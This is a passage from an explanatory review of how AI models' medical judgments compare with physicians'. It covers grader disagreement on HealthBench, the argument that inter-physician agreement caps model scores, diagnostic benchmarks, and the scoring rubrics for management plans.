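A fairly strict physician (one standard deviation stricter than average) marks criteria as met about 7 percentage points less often than the average physician. A fairly hard criterion has a pass rate about 17 points below average. Recruiting more lenient or stricter physicians would therefore do little to reduce split votes. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlier physicians, the split rate fell by 0.06 percentage points.

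Some of the 81.8% must reflect agreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas largely read it as disagreement. Verdicts also vary because one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, and both physicians can see the difference. We can roughly separate the two using the rate at which physicians split. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance among physicians judging the same case is half that rate, or about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18 (62%). Subtracting the 2.4% that comes from general strictness leaves about 60% of all the variance, which comes from physicians reacting differently to the same reply. The rest of the 81.8%, about 22% of the total variance, reflects real differences between replies.

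Two physicians might grade the same reply differently for two reasons. One may always object to something the other accepts, such as naming a drug before asking about allergies. Or a physician may judge the same reply differently on different days, as the pathologists did with their slides. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so it isn't possible to tell how much each reason contributes to the disagreement.

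Borgohain and Mariathas could predict only poorly which cases physicians would disagree on. The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance in verdicts but only 4% to 7% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Disagreement did not differ clearly between any two medical specialties. A prediction based on features such as the reply's length and the criterion's wording scored 0.58, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

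Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations, covering 8,526 cases, by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Where the user had left something out or phrased the question ambiguously, physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain (2.55 times the odds). Where the only uncertainty was medical, because the right answer isn't known, they disagreed on 13.4%, practically the same odds as where nothing was uncertain (1.01 times, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25).

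Suppose a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, and the reply gives a range of doses. One physician might pass the reply as useful, while another might fail it because it should have asked for the weight first. If someone else asks whether a supplement prevents migraine, and the trials conflict, both physicians can easily agree that a good reply states that the evidence is unclear.

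The labels explain only about 3% of the variation in splits, and the comparison doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying, some of which may be harder to judge. The result also covers only how physicians grade answers, and two physicians who both approve of an answer that admits uncertainty might still treat the patient differently. In Dash and colleagues' study, physicians who judged answers to questions without good evidence agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

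### The ceiling argument

Many researchers treat physicians' agreement with one another as the best score a model could get. Borgohain and Mariathas write that disagreement "sets a structural ceiling on performance", and Buckley and colleagues describe physicians' agreement as an upper bound for graders. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Physicians disagree about some cases.
2. The reference answers come from physicians.
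3. A model gives one answer to each case, which cannot match two physicians who disagree.
4. Therefore no model can match physicians on every case.

Disagreement among physicians limits how often a model can match them when individual physicians' judgments are the reference answers, but not when a laboratory result or a biopsy supplies the reference answer. In HealthBench, a model's verdict can match both physicians in the 77.5% of cases where they agree, and it always matches exactly one of them where they disagree. The highest possible average match is therefore 77.5% plus half of 22.5%, or just under 89%. This is higher than the physicians' 77.5% agreement with each other, so a model can match a physician more often than another physician does, contrary to what many people conclude.

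Suppose each case has a verdict that most physicians would give, and each physician independently gives it with probability p. Two physicians agree if both give the majority verdict or both give the other one:

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.775

This makes p about 0.87. In 1,000 cases, both physicians would give the majority verdict in 758, both would give the minority verdict in 17, and they would disagree in 225. A model that always gave the majority verdict would match any one physician in about 871 cases, compared with 775 for a second physician.

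This imaginary model has no more medical insight than the average physician, and it is wrong wherever the majority is wrong. It matches physicians better than they match each other only because it has none of the lapses and personal quirks that make individual physicians depart from the majority. A higher rate of agreement is therefore not proof of better judgment.

The calculation assumes that there are only two possible verdicts, that physicians decide independently, and that p is the same for every case. The last assumption is the least realistic. If physicians were unanimous on 55% of cases and evenly divided on the other 45%, two of them would still agree 77.5% of the time, but a model could match one physician at most 77.5% of the time on average. Real cases presumably fall between these extremes. Since missing information makes some cases much more divisive than others, 87% is probably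 too high.

In the German flashcard study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians agreed more with the majority of their colleagues than with individual colleagues. Buckley and colleagues' own results contradict the idea that physicians' agreement with one another sets an upper bound on a model's agreement with them. On one set of consultation notes, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with physicians' scores 82% of the time, while physicians agreed with one another 77% of the time. Where possible, the researchers compared the model with a score the physicians had reconciled, which is steadier than any one physician's.

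GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' disagreement keeps this figure low more than any weakness in GPT-4.1 does. With the same assumptions as above and a pass rate of 77%, a grader that always gave the majority verdict would have a macro-F1 of about 0.78 against individual physicians, so GPT-4.1 may have had room to improve even with that disagreement.

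Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* that a model trained on annotators' labels, errors included, can agree with the annotators more closely than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who followed the same rule but often departed from it at random. Each labelled half of 1,000 training examples, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. On new examples, the annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.16, but the model agreed with them at about 0.35, because the random errors had largely cancelled out. The difference grew when one annotator was more inclined to answer "yes" than the other, because the model learned a compromise between them. It shrank, and in some conditions disappeared, when the annotators used information the model didn't have. A physician who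 has examined the patient likewise has information that a model reading a summary lacks.

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) describes a test that can show a model is more accurate than human judges, such as physicians, even when nobody knows the right answers. Two physicians who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If one physician being right never makes the other less likely to be right, the chance that both are right is at least the product of their accuracies. The average accuracy of a large panel therefore can't be much above the square root of the rate at which its members agree. If they agree 77.5% of the time, the square root is 88%.

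How often a model matches the panel's majority verdict can serve as a minimum for the model's accuracy. To pass the test, a model would have to match the majority on clearly more than 88% of cases, well above 77.5%. Even then, for yes-or-no verdicts, the minimum is valid only if the model is right at least half the time when the majority is wrong. That is doubtful in medicine, because models learn from physicians' writing and ratings and may well have picked up the same mistakes.

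### When physicians agree and models don't

Disagreement among physicians can excuse a model's low score only if the physicians disagreed. In the study reported in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025), they mostly agreed. The researchers wrote 44 short cases about patients' right to decide for themselves, each ending in a yes-or-no question. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses help from the ambulance crew his wife has called. He is in distress but knows who and where he is, and the question is whether the crew should take him to hospital.

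Five physicians from emergency medicine, surgery and radiology answered the questions separately, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.77. Three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5, agreed with one another almost as well (0.73), but their answers often differed from the physicians'.

| Model | Matches with the physicians' majority, of 44 | Kappa | Matches after new prompts | Kappa after new prompts |
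|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27 | 0.32 | 39 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 | 26 | 0.14 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 | 0 | 38 | 0.73 |

Disagreement among physicians did not limit the models' scores here. The reference was the physicians' majority answer, so a model could in principle have matched all 44. The result is also a reason not to treat agreement among several models as a sign that they are right.

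Mugu and colleagues then adapted the models by changing only the prompts. For example, they added worked examples and hints, asked for step-by-step reasoning and reworded the questions, until they could remove no more mismatches. In one case, a teacher had brought a nine-year-old girl to hospital with a broken elbow that needed surgery, though not urgently. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini answered yes, because surgery was in the girl's best interest. The researchers had ChatGPT reword the question to ask whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority". Gemini then answered no, because a parent or guardian had to consent.

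The new wording nearly gives away the answer. The researchers also developed the prompts on the same 44 cases they used to measure the improvement, so the later kappas don't show how well the models would do on new cases. The improvement does suggest that the models already had the relevant knowledge but treated the question as medical, while the physicians treated it as one about consent. This is little help to people who ask such a question in ordinary words.

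All three models are now old, and it isn't clear whether newer ones would do better. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) put 60 other dilemmas to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models agreed with one another 79% of the time, with a kappa of 0.55. Much of the variation came from one small, older model, Llama-3-8B, which answered yes far less often than the others. The study did not compare the models' answers with physicians' answers.

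*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) provides a second example, from cancer treatment. Two oncologists checked a scoring program's verdicts on whether models' treatment decisions were correct, partly correct or incorrect. They agreed with each other on 22 of the 25 answers that both reviewed. They also upheld every "incorrect" verdict in their sample, though there were only nine. In all nine, the fault lay with the model's answer rather than with a standard that physicians dispute.

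## Agreement on diagnosis

Published success rates for models on diagnosis range from under 20% to 98%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers score a list of possible diagnoses.

### First on the list or anywhere on it

Suppose the 70-year-old man with the headache and painful jaw from the earlier examples has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, and a biopsy confirms it. A model's differential diagnosis lists migraine first, a jaw-joint problem second and giant cell arteritis third. The model is wrong by top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first condition, but right by top-3 accuracy, which counts any of the first three. A physician who reads the whole list could order the biopsy in time, while a patient who reads only the first line might take a painkiller and wait.

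Many studies use the Bond score, which physicians give to the list as a whole.

| Bond score | What the list contains |
|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis |
| 4 | Something very close, but not exact |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped |
| 2 | Something related, but unlikely to help |
| 0 | Nothing close |

The scale has no score of 1, and researchers often count a 4 or a 5 as a success. The position of a diagnosis on the list does not affect the score. One patient in Brodeur and colleagues' preprint had an infection with *Erysipelothrix*, a bacterium that people usually catch from animals or fish. OpenAI's o1-preview listed anthrax first and the *Erysipelothrix* infection third, and got a 5. GPT-4 left the infection off its list and got a 3.

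The gap between a model and specialists can also depend on the measure used. *Performance of Large Language Models Across Diagnostic Tasks*, a review covering diseases of the mouth and jaw, includes a study by Tomo and colleagues in which 80% of ChatGPT-4's lists of possible diagnoses contained the correct one, compared with 87% for specialists. But ChatGPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis first 62% of the time, compared with 82% for specialists.

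### Published case conferences

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested o1-preview on 143 case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences, an expert reasons through a difficult real case before learning the diagnosis, and developers have tested diagnostic programs on them since the 1950s. The preprint called the model's performance "superhuman", but the final version, published in *Science* in April 2026, dropped that word from the title and abstract.

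o1-preview named the correct diagnosis first in 52% of cases and had it somewhere on the list in 78.3%. If a close or potentially helpful suggestion also counts, the figure is 97.9%. All three percentages describe the same 143 answers.

The model may have seen some of these cases in training. Its lists contained the diagnosis in 79.8% of the 109 cases published before its training data ended in October 2023 and 73.5% of the 34 published later. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but 34 later cases are too few to rule out a real drop of 20 points.

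The Substack writer allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the researchers set no limit on the length of the list. An extra guess can raise a Bond score but never lower it. On 101 cases from an earlier study, o1-preview was right 66.3% of the time with its first diagnosis and 81.2% with its first ten. The objection is a good reason not to read 78.3% as the rate at which the model solves cases, but it doesn't affect the top-1 figures. Brodeur and colleagues report that the model beat physicians on those 101 cases with both its first diagnosis and its first ten. The objection is stronger for the paper's management cases, where a checklist gave points for each extra item.

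Those physicians had answered in the earlier study, however, and allenlimd also objects that five of the paper's six experiments rely on such comparison groups. The researchers generally reused the same cases, so he is mostly wrong that the earlier physicians worked on different ones. But different people may have graded the answers, and the physicians may have had different instructions or less time. These differences wouldn't change o1-preview's own scores, but they could more easily explain a small gap between the model and the physicians than a large one.

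Some of the differences between the model and physicians were uncertain. Six of the vignettes came from a set that researchers have never released, so the model cannot have memorised them. The model's median score on these was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using their usual reference sources, but with only six cases, the estimated advantage ranged from about zero to 41 percentage points. On another set, the model listed a median of 92% of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss, which was not significantly more than physicians listed.

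The paper also contains a clear example of a model and clinicians agreeing on a wrong answer. The researchers asked o1-preview for the probability of a disease before and after a test, using five cases that 553 physicians and other practitioners had already answered. In a case about urinary infection, an expert panel put the true probability after a positive test at 8.3% at most. In the preprint's figures, the practitioners' median estimate was 80% and the model's was 90%.

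### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment avoids both of allenlimd's objections, because physicians and models wrote lists for the same patients in the same study, and the researchers cut every list to five diagnoses. They chose patients at random from those admitted through the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and analysed 76. OpenAI's o1 and two internal-medicine physicians each wrote a list at three stages. At triage, they had little more than a nurse's note and the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. At the second stage, they also had the emergency physician's notes with test results, and at the third, the notes from admission to a ward or intensive care.

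Two other physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then scored the lists without being told who had written them, and usually could not tell. One grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The table gives the share of lists with a Bond score of 4 or 5.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
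| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 listed a correct or very close diagnosis for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. By admission, o1 led the better physician by only two patients, while the physicians differed from each other by seven. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. allenlimd describes o1's triage rate of 67.1% as how often it ranked the right diagnosis first, but the rate also includes cases where a correct or very close diagnosis ranked as low as fifth.

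allenlimd takes the narrowing gap as a sign that the model's advantage depends on scarce information. That may be right, but there is another possible reason. According to the preprint, the later notes included the treating doctors' own assessments and plans. By admission, o1 and both physicians were therefore reading a colleague's opinion of what was wrong, which would tend to bring their lists together.

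The graders gave the same score to only 54% of lists before they discussed their differences (kappa 0.51). Because they didn't know which lists were o1's, this inconsistency should add more random error than bias to the comparison. A bigger limitation is that two internists at one hospital don't represent physicians in general.

The physicians and o1 worked from the same text in the experiment, so the comparison is fair as a test of reading notes. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London points to the missing scans, heart tracings and "patient in front of you". The comparison may therefore understate what physicians can do, because they normally look at and question the patient.

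How much it matters that a model works only from text probably depends on the specialty. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* compared GPT-5.1, which read transcripts of simulated psychiatric interviews, with 108 clinicians who watched and heard them. The model did better than about 64% of the clinicians, most of whom were early in their careers. But psychiatric interviews consist largely of talk, and a transcript of an examination for appendicitis would leave out much more.

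Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, because emergency staff mostly have to decide who needs care first, where to send each patient and what to do immediately, and a more accurate list of possible diagnoses may not change those decisions. They also warn that models may perform better on cases that clinicians have tidied up for teaching than on messy records, and they ask for trials in actual care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds, in the same expert reaction, that nobody analysed which patients o1 got wrong, and that its errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

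### Strong final diagnoses and weak differentials

In the same month, Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the same city, published what seemed to be the opposite finding. Its *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reported that 21 models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

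*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in steps and, at each step, answered questions that asked them to select every correct option. An answer failed if it left out any correct option or included any wrong one.

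This rule lowers scores far more on a differential than on a final diagnosis. Suppose a question offers ten conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all ten right in about 20% of questions (0.85¹⁰). A final diagnosis usually has one correct option, so a model with the same skill scores much higher.

The paper's other figures suggest that most of the failed lists were partly right. Rao and colleagues plotted accuracy on five kinds of question on a five-pointed chart and used the area as an overall score. A model with 20% accuracy on differentials could score at most 0.68, even with 100% on everything else. Grok 4 scored 0.78, which requires at least 45% accuracy on differentials, so the accuracy measure presumably gave partial credit. In the researchers' statistical model, accuracy was about 21 points lower for differentials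 than for final diagnoses. That is a real weakness, but the gap is much smaller than the one between "90% right" and "80% failed".

The two studies differ in other ways too.

| | Brodeur and colleagues' emergency patients | Rao and colleagues' vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The diagnosis from the patient's full record | Every option in a reference work's answer key |
| Correct diagnosis plus a wrong one | Full marks | Fail |
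| Written-out reasoning before the answer | Yes | Switched off where possible |
| Physicians on the same cases | Two | None |

For the man with the headache, a list with giant cell arteritis and four unlikely conditions would get a 5 under Bond scoring. Under the all-or-nothing rule in the 21-model study, it would fail even if the biopsy confirmed giant cell arteritis. The Bond score doesn't measure whether the list as a whole is sensible, which matters to a physician deciding what to test for. The all-or-nothing rule gives a list with one debatable omission the same failing mark as a list of nonsense.

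Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on one answer too early, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. A failure rate alone can't show this, because a model also fails if it keeps too many possibilities open. No physicians answered the questions, and the researchers state that they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. In the emergency experiment, physicians also did worse when they had less information. Medical students marked the answers, with one student marking each, though the fixed answer key left little room for judgment.

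A different rubric can reverse the pattern. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, a study of hospital records for patients with acute poisoning, DeepSeek averaged 4.98 for its differentials, close to a perfect score. The graders valued comprehensive lists with reasons for and against each condition. Physicians did better on the current diagnosis, averaging 4.86. GPT-5.1 tended to list the correct diagnosis without choosing it as the main one.

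### Patients at a lung clinic

Bond scores and answer keys matter less when physicians and models must each give a single diagnosis. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, Bektaş Aksoy, Günaydın and colleagues (2026) studied 120 adults who came to a Turkish hospital in late 2025 with coughs, breathlessness and similar complaints. A lung specialist examined each patient, made a diagnosis and filled in a standard form. Three other specialists, who never met the patients, made independent diagnoses from the form and the chest X-rays, and the diagnosis that at least two of them gave became the reference answer. The researchers gave the same form and images to ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Microsoft Copilot, and sorted every diagnosis into one of 11 categories.

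| Compared with the reference diagnosis | Matches, of 120 | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examining specialist | 109 | 90.8% | 0.89 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 78 | 65.0% | 0.58 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 76 | 63.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58 | 48.3% | 0.39 |

The paper gives a kappa of 0.915 for the examining specialist, but this kind of kappa can't be higher than percent agreement, so the table uses 0.89, calculated from the paper's counts.

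Like the models, the three reference specialists had not seen the patients, but their majority diagnosis still matched the examining doctor's 91% of the time. The form and X-rays evidently contained enough information for specialists to reach the same diagnosis. The models scored lower either because they got less information from that material or because they distinguished between diagnoses differently.

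Results by disease give some support to both explanations. ChatGPT matched the specialists on all four cases of pneumonia, but it diagnosed pneumonia in 11 patients, so at least seven of those diagnoses disagreed with theirs. ChatGPT and Copilot missed all three lung cancers, and Gemini identified one. The sample is tiny, but lung cancer is the disease that patients would least want a model to miss. ChatGPT also matched only 5 of 11 cases of acute bronchitis, which overlaps with other chest infections and with the cough that lingers after them. No laboratory test definitively distinguishes these conditions, so some of the specialists' agreement may reflect shared training and local habit.

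The reference diagnoses were majority opinions and nobody followed up the patients, so a model might have been right in some cases where it disagreed with the majority.

The number of possible answers also affects such figures. *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure* compared four AI systems with physicians on real hospital patients. The systems' accuracy in judging whether a patient had heart failure ranged from 69% for DeepSeek to 86.5% for ChatGPT Plus. Half of those patients had the condition, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and DeepSeek's 69% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.38. ChatGPT's 65% in the lung clinic was better after correction for chance.

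### Why live patients may give lower figures

People who write up cases usually know the diagnosis before they begin, and they tend to include the facts that point to it and leave out much of what turned out not to matter. Editors also prefer cases that end in a definite diagnosis. In a clinic, some patients have symptoms that fit two conditions at once, or get better before anyone finds the cause, and clinic records have gaps and contradictions. But written cases are not always the easier test, because most clinic patients have common diseases, while the case conferences are difficult by design. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* reports, for example, that even the best model scored up to 25 points below a chief physician on the vignettes in a prenatal diagnosis exam.

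Part of the apparent gap also disappears when the scoring is the same. The lung clinic's 48% to 65% count only the top-ranked diagnosis, and by that measure o1-preview scored 52% on the case conferences, not 78%.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) had a similar result with real patients at a Boston primary care clinic. Patients typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Eight weeks after the visit, three physicians worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the records. AMIE had listed that diagnosis, or one very close to it, first for 55 of 98 patients (56%), in its top three for 75%, and in its top seven for 90%. When the researchers cut AMIE's lists and the clinicians' lists to the same length, physicians who didn't know the source rated them about equally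 good.

AMIE achieved this without an examination or any new tests. But the clinic had already ruled out emergencies, and the researchers excluded patients with mental health complaints, pregnant patients and anyone who could only use a phone. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. That diagnosis often rested on the judgment of the clinician at the visit, who could have read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE tended to be more accurate for these patients, perhaps because their complaints were simpler, but perhaps also because some clinicians followed the list.

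### When physicians see the model's answer first

Agreement between clinicians and an AI system means less when the clinicians have already seen the system's answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online primary care visits in which an AI system gave clinicians a list of possible diagnoses. The clinicians chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of visits and the first one listed in 60.9%. Some would surely have reached the same diagnosis without the list, but these figures can't show how many.

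*Medical clinical minds meet artificial intelligence* (Cofini, Muselli and colleagues, 2026) reported that 89% of Italian physicians agreed or strongly agreed with a correct diagnosis from ChatGPT. The 529 physicians read about a 32-year-old with fever, tiredness, swollen glands in the groin and a genital ulcer. They then rated how strongly they agreed with each of three diagnoses from GPT-3.5, only one of which was correct. The 89% seems far higher than any agreement figure from the lung clinic, but it leaves out the physicians' ratings of the two incorrect diagnoses.

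The physicians rated the correct diagnosis 4.07 out of 5 on average, and the others 2.57 and 1.82. This suggests that physicians can spot a good answer among weaker ones in a fairly typical case. But the survey covered only one case, and the researchers had asked three clinicians to remove any medically unsound suggestions beforehand. Recognising a correct diagnosis is also easier than producing one, and the survey doesn't measure how often the physicians and the model would agree if they worked separately.

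### Newer models on emergency records

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models that anyone can download, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. None is among the strongest commercial models, so the results don't show the best that current AI can do.

The researchers built the test from the records of patients with chest pain at a Boston hospital. A model received the triage information and the patient's history, then had to order each examination, blood test or scan at a stated price and decide when it had enough information for a diagnosis. An automated grader compared the model's diagnosis with the discharge diagnosis. An answer counted as correct only if its main diagnosis was the cause of the chest pain, which is a stricter rule than the Bond score's.

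Qwen3.8-27B correctly diagnosed about half of the 400 patients, the most of any model. The researchers also checked 139 patients with a condition that can kill quickly, such as a heart attack or a torn aorta. When given only text, the ten models missed between 24% and 45% of these diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B missed 30%, more than a model with a lower overall score.

Every model did better when it received the whole record at once, and most lost between a fifth and three-fifths of that benefit when they had to choose the tests themselves. In failed heart attack cases, for example, models typically looked at one measurement of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage, when three were available and the diagnosis depended on the change over time. This weakness doesn't show up in vignettes that list all the results. In 45% of the failed cases, the same model was also wrong with the full record, so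 poor choice of tests was only part of the problem. The set-up also penalised some reasonable choices, because a request for a test the hospital had never done returned no result but still counted against the model.

Wu and colleagues gave the same task to four emergency physicians in China. On the 307 cases kept in the study, the physicians averaged 2.70 on the five-point scale and missed 33.6% of the dangerous diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B, which was also given the electrocardiograms, averaged 3.41 and missed 24.8%. The physicians read machine-translated American records in an unfamiliar program, and each had a different set of patients. Their individual miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%, so the model could appear clearly better or roughly equal, depending on which physician it was compared with.

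## Agreement on tests, treatment and prevention

Management means the decisions doctors make after a diagnosis, such as which tests to order, what to treat and when to wait. Several plans can be reasonable for the same condition. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2-centimetre lump found by chance in a hospital patient's upper lung. Doctors might do a biopsy immediately if the patient is unlikely to come back, or schedule one for later if the health system reliably follows people up. A patient reluctant to have an invasive procedure might have a PET scan instead, and one with a short life expectancy might need only repeat scans.

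All four patients have the same lump. If researchers describe the lump but not the patient's circumstances, physicians can give four different defensible plans, and a model's answer can match only some of them.

### Five management cases and a checklist

Goh and colleagues built five cases of this kind from a medical podcast about decisions with no clear right answer. A panel of five people wrote a rubric for each case that gave points for every answer they considered reasonable. The researchers then randomly assigned 92 US physicians to use their usual resources either with GPT-4 or without it, and gave them an hour to complete as many cases as they could. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview, which they also tested on diagnosis.

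| Who answered | Median score |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 42% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% |
| Physicians with usual resources | 34% |

Goh and colleagues explain that a higher score means a more comprehensive answer, but that no particular score is the threshold for good care.

allenlimd objects that the rubric adds points and almost never takes them away. One question, about unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns 1 point, and so does checking whether the patient has enough to eat. Needless or wrong tests cost nothing. Goh and colleagues had themselves warned that they didn't penalise wrong answers and that longer answers might score better for their length alone.

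An invented example shows how much this can matter. A patient has lost 8 kilograms without trying, and the rubric has ten items worth 1 point each. A physician asks about the patient's mood, orders a blood count, a thyroid test and a chest X-ray, and plans to decide what else to do when the results arrive. A model lists 15 steps. Nine are on the rubric, and the other six, including a bone marrow biopsy, are unnecessary.

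| Answer | Steps on the rubric | Needless steps | Score with no deductions | Score if each needless step costs a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 4 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| Model | 9 | 6 | 90% | 30% |

The physician might order several of the remaining tests a week later, but the rubric counts only what is in the written answer.

Brodeur and colleagues' scores for choosing the next test have a similar weakness. allenlimd describes a case in which o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, and four specialist consultations. The patient had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, and the plan still scored 1 out of 2, the score for "helpful".

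The objection doesn't show that o1-preview gave bad advice. To score 89%, the model had to name most of what the panels considered reasonable, which could help a physician check for omissions. A tendency to write at length probably doesn't explain the whole result either, because GPT-4 has the same tendency and scored only 42%. But the comparison is imperfect, because different physicians graded the two models' answers and o1-preview may have written more.

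The comparison with physicians is weaker. Physicians working without GPT-4 spent an average of eleven and a half minutes on each case, and people typing under time pressure leave out things they would do in practice. The 55-point gap is good evidence that o1-preview can list more reasonable steps than a physician writes down in that time, but much weaker evidence of which would choose the better plan.

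Physicians with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. In the Science Media Centre's collection of reactions, Wei Xing suggests that the physicians may have deferred to the model. Similar scores aren't enough to establish this, because two answers can earn the same number of points for different items.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer method to compare Google's AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. Patient actors presented 100 scenarios to AMIE and to the physicians, with three text-chat visits per scenario. Three specialists then judged each plan without knowing who had written it. After the first visit, they rated the overall plan appropriate in 95% of scenarios for AMIE and 72% for the physicians. After the third, the figures were 98% and 81%.

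The specialists also judged whether each plan avoided inappropriate tests and treatments, so a plan could be marked down for listing too many. After the third visit, 88% of AMIE's plans and 90% of the physicians' avoided inappropriate tests, which was not a significant difference. After the second visit, AMIE's plans avoided inappropriate treatments more often (99% compared with 91%). AMIE's advantage in this study therefore can't come simply from listing every possible test and treatment.

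One of the largest gaps was in whether the treatment advice was precise enough, at 96% for AMIE and 62% for physicians after the first visit. Some of that gap may be due to the format, because physicians had to type their plans as free text, whereas a hospital's ordering system often fills in standard doses. The scenarios also had definitive answers, which makes them easier to score but less like the lung example.

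### Forty shoulders and six surgeons

Surgeons disagree about how to treat a first shoulder dislocation. Oudintsov, Bahlawane and colleagues (2025), in *Widely Available Large Language Models Are Not a Reliable Source*, tested whether ChatGPT 3.5 could help. They invented 40 patients by drawing 15 characteristics, such as age, sport, alcohol use and bone damage, mostly at random. Shoulder specialists then adjusted the cases to make them more realistic.

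Six surgeons (three residents and three shoulder specialists) from one Berlin hospital department chose one of five treatments for each patient. The options were no surgery, two open operations to add bone, and two keyhole operations. ChatGPT received the main parts of five published studies and answered all the cases in two separate sessions.

| Who gave the same answer | Cases, of 40 | Share |
|---|---|---|
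| All three residents | 14 | 35% |
| All three specialists | 13 | 32.5% |
| All six surgeons | 6 | 15% |
| ChatGPT in both sessions | 28 | 70% |
| All six surgeons and ChatGPT | 5 | 12.5% |

The 12.5% is low mainly because the surgeons were unanimous in only six cases, which capped it at 15%. ChatGPT matched them in five of those six. There is no sign that it tended to differ from the surgeons when they all agreed, though six cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

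Comparing the model's 70% agreement with itself to the surgeons' 15% also exaggerates the difference, because two answers are more likely to match than six. Suppose ChatGPT has a usual answer and one alternative for each case, and gives the usual answer equally often in every case. To match itself 70% of the time, it would have to give the usual answer about 82% of the time. Six sessions would then all agree in about 30% of cases. That is still twice the surgeons' rate, but ChatGPT's two answers gave different treatment plans in 12 of the 40 cases.

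Oudintsov and colleagues also sorted the answers into no surgery, open surgery and keyhole surgery, and took the majority answer among residents and among specialists. The two groups then agreed in 65% of cases, and ChatGPT agreed with each of them in 55%, which is not much less often. Much of the disagreement was therefore about which operation to do.

But the surgeons and the model seem to have used different facts about the patients. The surgeons recommended no surgery for 70% of patients over 40, and more often chose keyhole surgery for those with a torn rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder. ChatGPT's choices had no detectable link to age. It chose surgery more often for drinkers, but the researchers tested 13 characteristics, so one such link could easily be chance. The lack of a link to age is more worrying, because age was the strongest influence on the surgeons'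 choices.

The result can't be generalised far. All six surgeons worked in one department with shared routines, so surgeons from different hospitals might agree even less. The random combinations may also have produced cases surgeons rarely see. ChatGPT 3.5 is also long out of date. In another orthopaedic study, cited by Oudintsov and colleagues, it matched surgeons' suggestions 40% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4.

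### How much risk to accept

A kidney biopsy can show which disease a patient has and therefore how to treat it, but it occasionally causes serious bleeding, so doctors have to decide when the information is worth the risk. *Large Language Models’ Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy* (Toal, Hill and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with 1,181 kidney specialists and trainees from 83 countries.

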